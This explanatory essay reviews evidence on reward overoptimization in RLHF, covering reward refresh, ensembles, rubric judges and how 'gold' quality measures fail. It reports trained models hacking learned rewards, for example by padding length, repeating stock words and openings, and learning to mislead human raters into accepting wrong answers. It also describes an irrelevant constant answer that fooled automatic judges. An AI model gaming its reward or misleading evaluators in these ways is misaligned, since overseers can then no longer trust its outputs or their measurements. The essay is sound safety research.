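# The public evidence that reward refresh, ensembles and rubric judges have tamed reward overoptimization

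## What overoptimization is and what taming it would mean

Reward overoptimization is the stage in training a language model when its score keeps rising but the quality of its answers falls. The score comes from a second, learned model, which developers use because nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply. As the first model is trained to score well, quality rises with the score for a while, then levels off and drops. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

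Overoptimization can have specific symptoms. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write short stories, rewarding it with a learned score of what human readers like. The score rose steadily, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

Three remedies for overoptimization have a good reputation. The first, reward refresh, means collecting new preferences on the current model's answers and retraining the scoring model on them. The second is to use several scoring models, either by combining their scores (an ensemble) or by merging their parameters into a single model (weight averaging). The third, rubric rewards, uses a language model as a judge to score each answer against a written list of criteria. The optimistic view is that these remedies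 now keep overoptimization under control. Whether the public evidence supports that view depends a good deal on what "under control" means.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with people who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to those choices. This is typically a language model whose last layer puts out a single number instead of words. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning paired comparisons into scores, the probability that a person prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ for the prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

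$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The comparisons also constrain the scores only for answers similar to the ones people read, and the reward model extrapolates for the rest.

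The language model in training is the policy. In a survey of the field, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy $\pi$ writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the policy as it stood before this stage of training. KL divergence, in nats, measures that movement. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability now and its probability at the start, averaged over many answers the current policy writes. It is zero if the policy has not changed. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat.

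Proximal policy optimization (PPO) optimizes this objective through many small updates to the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Best-of-n sampling optimizes without updating the policy, by drawing n answers from it and keeping the one with the highest score.

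The proxy reward is the score that the optimization procedure maximizes. The gold score is the measure of quality that a study treats as the truth and keeps out of training. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward by exploiting flaws in the reward rather than by giving better answers.

Those flaws are still easy to find in single reward models. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed but built to look just as good. On average, the models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Every model did poorly on at least one type of flaw, and several fell below chance on at least one. When the flawed answer lacked the proper caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model picked the sound answer only 21% of the time.

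### The measured curve

Practitioners had often seen quality fall as reward rose, but nobody had measured the effect carefully before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it with human judges was too expensive, because it takes enough judgments to detect small differences at many points along the curve. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. This gold model labelled the answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. Then they optimized GPT-3 family policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Nearly all the reinforcement learning ran without a KL penalty to restrain the policy.

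In each case the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the curves well if one measures distance as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n,

$$\text{gold} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$\text{gold} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ how strongly it later declines. Both depend on the reward model and its data. The gold score is measured in standard deviations, and the researchers shifted it so that the starting policy averages zero.

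Best-of-n is the easier case to work through because its KL divergence can be computed directly from n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This example uses $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, chosen to keep the numbers round.

| Distance d | KL (nats) | Answers sampled per prompt (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
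| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Picking the best of 147 answers raises quality by one standard deviation. Picking the best of 22,000 takes 150 times as much computation and loses a quarter of that gain. At 24 million, which is beyond the range of the published experiments, the chosen answer is no better than a random one, although it has the highest proxy reward. Gao and colleagues chose the formula behind these figures after seeing data for up to n = 1,000 answers, then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it held.

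Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward, so distances under the two methods are not comparable. Differentiating the second formula gives a peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ is roughly proportional to the length of the run. A run 50% longer than the ideal therefore keeps 89% of the peak gain, and a run twice as long keeps 61%. The decline is shallow at first, so a noisy measure of quality could easily miss it.

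Because the formula has $a/b$ in an exponent, a small reduction in $b$ moves the peak much farther out. With $a = 1$, cutting $b$ from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from a distance of about 20 to about 55. Gao and colleagues found that $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while $a$ hardly changed. More comparison data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. A remedy that lowers $b$ can therefore move the peak past the end of a training run without removing it, so a longer run could still reach it.

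Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extrapolation. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, for example, the reward model may credit length without limit, and a policy under enough optimization pressure will produce answers far longer than any the labellers saw. If the proxy were instead just the gold score plus random noise, choosing answers with a high proxy reward would partly select for lucky noise. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy, but under mild assumptions about the noise it would never fall.

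The same study found that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given KL distance. It made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, as stopping the run early would have done, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings. The 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as the 1.2-billion-parameter one, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. That is mildly reassuring about scale, but it rests on two policy sizes.

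The gold model is itself a stand-in for human preferences, and Gao and colleagues did not measure the gap between its labels and what people want. Later runs that used other measures show broadly the same pattern. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's RLHF course describes one in which Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of them. Lambert's accompanying textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that after roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other.

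The runs by Baldo and colleagues are more recent and show an outright fall in quality. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters with about 3 billion active, for 200 steps of 512 answers each and measured quality with outside benchmarks. On counselling conversations, the unprotected run peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. On creative writing, it fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Meanwhile, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost nothing to about 60%.

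### The optimistic claim, weak and strong

The weak form of the optimistic claim is that the remedies delay the decline or make it smaller. The strong form is that they remove it in practice, which requires the peak to lie beyond any length of training a developer would want, even if $b$ is not exactly zero.

The weak form has plenty of support. Gao and colleagues recommended periodic retraining of the reward model, and their formula gives a reason. Suppose a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stretches, with a new reward model for each, that distances add up across stretches, and that every new reward model has the same $a$ and $b$ as the last. Each stretch then contributes $(d/k)\,(a - b\log(d/k))$, and the total is

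$$\text{gold} = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

Refresh adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. For a fixed number of rounds, the gold score still peaks, but the peak is $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high as without refresh. If the rounds continue at a fixed spacing and each ends before its own peak, the gold score rises linearly without limit. Under these assumptions refresh achieves the strong form, so the dispute is over whether the assumptions hold. Gao and colleagues said that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, and left finding that limit to later work.

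Put intuitively, the argument is that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the policy currently writes, and fresh labels correct it on those answers. But human labels may arrive too slowly, or be too few, to keep up with a policy that changes every step. Retraining may also fail to remove the faults. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that policy and evaluator adapt to each other and often settle on shared blind spots. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, a controlled study of repeated retraining, found that overoptimization decreases from one round to the next, which is almost exactly the weak claim.

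Baldo and colleagues also belong in the weak camp. They kept the reward model and added penalties, which a language model writes during training when it finds a suspicious habit among the high-scoring answers. A judge then lowers the score of every answer that shows the habit. In counselling, the run with penalties fell 0.12 points, from a peak of 3.92 to a final 3.80, while the run without them fell 0.32. In creative writing, the losses were 1.6 with penalties and 4.1 without. Scores peaked higher and fell less with the penalties, but they still fell. Baldo and colleagues wrote that staying free of exploits with reward models alone, or combinations of them, is "hard, if not impossible".

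The strong form is harder to find. For reward models, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) come closest in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, writing that cautious use of an ensemble "practically eliminates overoptimization" in best-of-n sampling with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters. For rubrics, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) come closest in *CARE*. They consider fixed rubrics certain to be hacked, and report that only their own method, which rewrites the rubrics at every step, kept improving throughout 300 steps. Their policies had 7 billion parameters, and they measured win rate against GPT-4.1's answers, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. Both groups also showed runs with less protection or none. Neither claimed anything about a frontier-size model, and nobody appears to have defended the strong form for such a model in print.

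Several people have rejected the claim that overoptimization has been tamed. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that RLHF cannot be run for too long because the model soon learns to game the reward model (reposted in Willison 2024). Lambert lists ensembles among the useful mitigations but calls overoptimization a problem that RLHF "can never fully solve", because the reward is a learned model. *Chasing the Tail* argues that rubrics can help by separating excellent answers from very good ones, where the pressure is greatest. Yet *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and decay under rubric rewards, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a stronger judge does not prevent hacking when the rubric omits important faults.

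### Four tests

An experiment that could support the strong form for the models people now use would have to pass four tests.

1. Something that training did not use measures the quality of the answers.
2. Optimization continues past the point at which an unprotected run peaks.
3. The study shows such an unprotected run for comparison.
4. The policy is of frontier size.

The first test is included because the proxy reward rises whether or not a run is overoptimizing. A measure closely related to the reward has a milder form of the same problem, since it may share the reward's errors.

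The second is the easiest for a study to fail without anyone noticing. In the worked example, a researcher who stopped at n = 100 would see the gold score rise throughout, with or without a remedy. Under reinforcement learning, the decline is even easier to miss because it starts gradually. A run should therefore go well past the point where the gold score peaks without the remedy, perhaps to twice that length, before a flat curve is much evidence that the remedy works. The number of steps isn't enough to judge by, because a remedy that slows the policy down moves it less in the same number of steps. It can then seem to prevent overoptimization when it has only had the same effect as stopping early. Reporting the KL divergence or the proxy reward reached helps to distinguish the two, as long as the optimization method stays the same.

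The third test is whether a run without the remedy declines in the same setting. The position of the peak depends on the reward model's size and data, so 300 steps may be long in one setting and short in another, and only a run without the remedy can show which. If that run never declines, there was no overoptimization for the remedy to prevent.

The fourth test concerns model size. Lambert's *Lecture 1* puts modern language models at billions to trillions of parameters, but almost any experiment would pass at the lower end of that range. A more useful threshold is hundreds of billions of parameters, or a leading company's flagship model if the company does not disclose its size. Gao and colleagues found that policy size mattered little, but this is weak evidence that the threshold is too strict. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and they cautioned that their curves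 may break down once models can deliberately manipulate the reward, which theirs could not. The counselling and story-writing runs of Baldo and colleagues pass the first three tests but fail the fourth, at 35 billion parameters.

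## How studies measure true quality, and how the measures fail

Nobody can measure the true quality of an answer directly, so every gold score is a stand-in. Researchers have taken these scores from larger reward models, held-out reward models, stronger language-model judges, paid raters, public voting sites and task benchmarks. These sources differ greatly in cost, but it matters more how many errors they share with the training reward, because shared errors can hide overoptimization completely.

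### Shared errors and fixed biases

Write the gold score as true quality plus the measure's bias, $g = q + b$. Between two checkpoints of a training run, it changes by

$$\Delta g = \Delta q + \Delta b.$$

Suppose the proxy reward and the gold score both favour length. The policy learns to write longer answers, and true quality falls by 0.3 points. If the extra length adds 1.0 point to the proxy reward and 0.5 to the gold score, then even after subtracting the loss in quality, the proxy rises by 0.7 and the gold score by 0.2.

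*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a gold score from simulated annotators can barely separate a policy trained on preferences from one trained only on length. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. With a learned reward, the average answer to web questions grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. They then replaced the learned reward with one that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On web questions, simulated annotators built on OpenAI models preferred the length-trained policy's answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. Length alone doesn't explain these preferences, because the length-trained policy's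 answers to web questions averaged only 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty pushed that policy towards more descriptive writing.

A constant bias is much less of a problem. If a judge marks every answer ten points too low, $\Delta b$ is zero and the whole curve shifts down without changing shape, so the bias can't make the gold score fall while quality holds steady or rises. *Rubric Dropout* rests its main finding on this argument. In its medical run, with an 8-billion-parameter policy and no protection, the gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. The gap between the scores might only mean that one judge is stricter, so the researchers ignored its size and compared the directions of the curves.

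The argument fails if the bias varies with the policy's style. If the gold judge underrates bulleted lists and the policy drifts towards them, $b$ falls, and the gold score can fall even if quality has not changed. A "fixed" bias has to be the same amount for every answer. A judge that always adds a point per hundred words follows a constant rule, but its bias still grows as answers lengthen.

*Rubric Dropout* acknowledges this limit and offers other evidence that the decline was real. Late in training, the unprotected policy's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in the science run every answer hit the length limit. A bias in the gold judge toward certain formatting is unlikely to explain the decline.

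### Reward models in place of people

A larger reward model is the easiest gold measure to use repeatedly, since it scores an answer in one pass. Gao and colleagues defined true quality as the gold model's score, so their experiments can reveal any failure of the proxy to copy the gold model, but not a fault in the gold model itself. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxies learn the same preference from its labels, and longer answers count as better. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas human labellers disagree with one another and with themselves.

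A held-out reward model, such as the one Anthropic trained on the other half of its preference data, is closer to real practice. It needs no new labels, although splitting the data leaves each model with less to train on. It can detect gains that depend on the particular comparisons in one half. But if raters tend to prefer confident or long answers, both halves contain that preference. In experiments on ensembles, a judge that was not trained on the reward data revealed more hacking.

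### Stronger language-model judges

In 2026, the usual gold measure in experiments on rubric rewards is a frontier model, often from a different company than the training judge. A stronger judge can catch missing steps and unsupported claims that a cheap one gives credit for. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a panel of three, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Rubric Dropout* could run its gold judge every 20 steps but not on every training answer, because it cost $3 per million input tokens, against $0.15 for the training judge.

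Length is the best documented weakness of these judges. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions, has a GPT-4 model compare each answer with a baseline model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be concise or detailed. Its win rate against its own standard answers, which should be 50%, was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. They corrected for this by fitting a regression to the judge's choices:

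$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta\ell / s) + \psi\gamma_x\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's quality relative to the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ for the difference in length, $s$ for the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The weights $\phi$ and $\psi$ differ from model to model. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. With this adjustment, the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with the voting site Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but this measures agreement with voters, who may themselves prefer longer answers.

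Length correction did not make AlpacaEval safe from deliberate gaming. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question. The correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, because the answer was short. The best verified model had a corrected win rate of 57.5%. The program also scored above the best models listed on two other benchmarks with a GPT-4 judge, with 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers had set out to fool the judge, and constant answers that were merely persuasive won less than 1% of the time, so an ordinary training run is unlikely to find the same trick. But reinforcement learning also searches for high scores, and a judge can give a high score to an irrelevant answer.

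Ordinary failures matter more for a gold score than exotic ones. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and that they prioritized style over factuality.

Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often. Using one model's answers to mark another's inflated the scores of models weaker than the marker, especially those from the same company.

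Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same effect in judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For $n$ judges with average error correlation $\bar\rho$, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

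which comes to about 1.4 for these three. Changing the type of judge may not help either: *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automatic grader.

More encouragingly, Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of open models of up to 9 billion parameters. So a frontier gold judge is fairly independent of a small training judge, the pairing that many academic experiments use. A company that trains against a frontier judge would find it much harder to get an independent check from another frontier judge. Even the 0.07 figure comes from ordinary pairs of answers, and optimization may push a policy towards exactly the errors that the two judges share.

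### Paid raters

Human raters cost far more than model graders. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid $1.50 to $3 for each judgement on a question about a long passage, and up to $9 for each judgement on a program. Their study took 150 hours of rating, even though it compared policies only before and after training. *Rubric Dropout* used a model to grade 1,000 answers at each of 30 checkpoints. Paying people to do the same grading would cost $45,000 to $90,000 for a single run at the rates for passage questions.

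Human raters can notice odd or useless answers that a learned reward misses, but they can also share the reward's errors. Wen and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on tasks with known correct answers. When the reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena votes, raters' approval of the policy's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points. In another setup, approval of the policy's programs rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely changed in either setup. With a reward model built for the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

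The programming results show why rater approval was such a poor gold score. The training reward for programs was whether they passed the two simplest tests, chosen to imitate how raters check code. Raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with that reward and only 0.49 with actual correctness. Raters had 10 minutes per program and 3 minutes per question. Experts without a time limit would do better, and the answer key for the questions came from people working that way, but using such experts during a training run would cost even more.

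### Public votes and the LMArena dispute

Public voting replaces paid raters with volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, users put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. The votes cost a developer little money, but as Zheng and colleagues note, a new model usually needs weeks or months to collect enough of them. Votes can show whether a broad public likes a model's answers to questions that no benchmark author thought of. They are less likely to reveal factual errors that voters don't check. If the reward model was trained on similar votes, the gold score also rewards much the same qualities as the proxy.

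Chatbot Arena voters' tastes include style. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added answer length and counts of headers, bold text and lists to the regression that ranks the site's models. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. The correction is observational, so it can remove real merit, for example when a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe how the site later extended the method to emoji and sentiment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival site that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

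When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, one called Maverick took second place on LMArena. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* noted that the ranked model was an "experimental chat version", not the one Meta had released. In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". By 12 April the standard Maverick ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which added that score differences between models were often marginal.

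Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. Picking the variant with the highest score selects partly for luck. To demonstrate this, they submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069. They also ran a simulation, but the paper reports its gains inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

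Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and that any developer could test variants. It estimated that private testing raises a score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena also planned to label the score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

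Arena has a good case that luck alone can't produce a large, lasting gain. The identical copies had margins of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 20 points, and fresh votes would remove them. But fresh votes don't remove an advantage gained by tuning a model to voters' tastes. Arena argued that any sizeable gain must reflect a substantially better model, but this assumes that voters' preference is the right definition of "better", which is what a study of overoptimization questions. A developer who chooses among 27 variants by their votes is also doing best-of-n with the votes as the proxy reward, so the votes can no longer serve as an independent gold score.

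### Task benchmarks

Benchmarks with answer keys share the fewest errors with a preference reward, because a wrong answer is marked wrong however long or charming it is. They are easy to rerun and can detect a loss of accuracy. But they don't measure much of what RLHF is meant to improve, such as tact, tone and good prose.

Benchmarks for open-ended answers cover more of an answer's quality, but they usually rely on a judge again. In HealthBench, for example, a model grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with a weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. HealthBench's criteria were independent of the training criteria, but a policy that learns to satisfy checklists in general could still score higher on it.

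Training a model on material similar to a benchmark's questions also makes the benchmark a weaker measure of quality. Arena-Hard takes its questions from Chatbot Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

### What a rise or a fall can support

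A gold score that falls while the proxy reward rises is strong evidence of overoptimization, even when the gold measure is imperfect. Training pushes answers towards whatever the proxy reward overrates, and if the gold measure overrates the same things, the gold score rises too. For the gold score to fall when quality hasn't, the measure must be biased against features that training adds. That can happen, but researchers can check for it by reading the answers or trying a second measure. A rising gold score is evidence of better answers only to the extent that the measure is independent of the reward.

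| Gold measure | What a continued rise supports | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | The proxy still tracks the gold model | Faults in the gold model |
| Held-out reward model | Gains don't depend on one set of comparisons | Biases common to all the raters |
| Stronger judge | Gains survive a closer reading | Errors that both judges make |
| Paid raters | People approve of more answers | Convincing mistakes |
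| Public votes | Users like the answers better | Unchecked facts and appealing style |
| Benchmark with an answer key | More answers are correct | Decline in anything the questions don't cover |

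## Retraining the reward model on fresh samples in controlled experiments

Reward refresh repeats four steps:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the current policy.
2. Have people, or a model standing in for them, pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Retrain the reward model on the new choices, with or without the old ones.
4. Optimize the policy against the retrained reward model, then return to the first step.

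Ordinary RLHF stops after one pass, so its reward model is never trained on the answers the policy produces later. Suppose the policy has learned to give confident wrong answers because they score well. The starting policy rarely produced such answers, so the first set of comparisons contains few of them. In the second pass, they appear in many of the sampled pairs and lose to better answers, so the retrained reward model scores them lower.

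Labelling more of the starting policy's answers would not have the same effect. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let $L_i(r)$ be the average error of reward model $r$ on pairs written by the policy at step $i$. Fitting $r$ to the first set of comparisons minimizes $L_1$, but the policy update at step $i$ needs the $r$ that minimizes $L_i$. A reward model that could reproduce human preferences exactly would minimize both. Real reward models can't, so they trade accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others. More labels on the starting policy's answers bring the model closer to the best trade-off for those answers, but even unlimited data would not make it the best trade-off for the later policy's answers.

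### Four rounds against a gold model

The fullest controlled test of this retraining loop is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label comparisons and measure quality. In each round, they added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration, and computed the gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

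The first round is ordinary RLHF, so it serves as the baseline without retraining. The policy overoptimized badly in that round, and its gold score turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. When the policy was restarted each round, the gold score stayed positive at those distances by the fourth round under every method of handling the data. The proxy and gold scores also moved closer together from round to round. But the gains flattened after three rounds, and Wolf and colleagues still found a small amount of overoptimization after the fourth in every configuration.

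They also put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared the two distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the distributions match. In every round, the mismatch grew again at high KL. Two reward models can give similar scores on average and still differ on the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones optimization favours.

The researchers trained each new reward model on the latest round's comparisons alone, on an equal sample from every round with the total held constant, or on all the comparisons collected so far. Using all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, mainly between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage must come from quantity, since by the fourth round this reward model had four times as much data as the others. The runs that used only the latest data are a cleaner test of freshness, because their fourth reward model was trained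 on no more comparisons than the first. The policy in those runs still avoided the collapse.

The baseline was easy to beat, though. Gao and colleagues had found that extra comparisons made little difference below about 2,000, and the first round had about 1,000. A company that starts with a large reward model and hundreds of thousands of comparisons has fewer errors for refresh to remove, so it may not see as large an improvement.

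Combining the reward models from successive rounds was less useful than combining the data from those rounds. At 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models so far worked about as well as using the newest one alone. At 160 million, using either the mean or the lowest of their scores worked almost as well as pooling all the data.

### Restarting the policy or carrying it forward

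The last choice was where the policy should start each round. Wolf and colleagues compared going back to the original checkpoint, continuing from the policy that the previous round produced, and starting between the two. For the third option they interpolated the parameters,

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}},$$

where $\eta$ sets how much of the last round's training to keep. Zero keeps none of it, and one is the same as continuing.

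Restarting the policy from the original checkpoint was the most robust approach. Policies that continued without restarting overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. The data was not the cause, because restarted policies whose reward models learned from the same kind of sampled data improved every round. The researchers attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that after long optimization the policy gives nearly the same answer each time and reinforcement learning has little to choose between. The new comparisons are probably also less informative, since the two answers in each pair are so alike.

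Interpolated policies improved steadily on average, and they improved more with the larger reward model. But the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover with interpolation, and interpolation never caught up with restarting. The researchers suspect it might after more rounds.

The four rounds contain 24,000 PPO steps, but the best policy at the end had been through only the last 6,000. The procedure used the earlier policies to produce better training data for the reward model, then discarded them. The positive result therefore doesn't show that quality keeps rising through one long optimization.

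The difference shows up in the formula for refresh derived from Gao and colleagues' curve. That calculation let distances add up across rounds, which gave a bonus of $b\,d\log k$ after $k$ rounds. With restarts there is no such bonus. The gold score in round $k$ is

$$\text{gold}_k = d\,(a_k - b_k \log d),$$

where $d$ is the distance covered in that round alone. Earlier rounds can help only by improving the coefficients, that is, by making the reward model better. For the peak to keep rising without limit, the coefficients would have to keep improving, and the flattening after three rounds points the other way.

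A developer who wants one good model may not mind restarting, since it wastes some computation but still produces a better final policy than a single round would have. The result supports the weak form of the optimistic claim well, but the strong form much less, even before considering the policy's size.

### Experiments that kept the policy going

Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 carried the policy forward and had more success. Their settings differ in ways that help to explain why.

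Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model without any new labels. They reused the original comparisons but gave more weight to pairs that the current policy was likely to write. If $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, the weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)}.$$

With this weight, the average error on the old pairs equals the expected error on new ones. The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 sampled answers. An 8-billion-parameter gold model compared the policy's summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries. After three stages, a 1-billion-parameter policy won 73.6% of comparisons, against 62.9% for PPO with a fixed reward model. At 6.9 billion parameters, using GRPO instead of PPO, the policy won 79.8% with their method and 64.9% with a fixed reward model.

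Much of the improvement came from a change other than the reweighting. At each stage the researchers also reset the KL penalty, so that it held the policy near its most recent version instead of the original. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%. Resetting the penalty while keeping the old reward model raised that to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild, because the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. A pair that had become a million times more likely counted for at most 1.4% more. The study makes a good theoretical case for retraining on the current policy's distribution, but its experiments are weaker evidence that the retraining caused the improvement.

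In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and updated the reward model at every step. Their reward model compared each solution with a reference answer. For each update, they took a solution that a rule-based checker had marked correct, had a language model alter it to end in a wrong answer, and trained the reward model to score the original above the altered version. The checker misses many correct solutions, but 96% of the solutions it accepts are correct.

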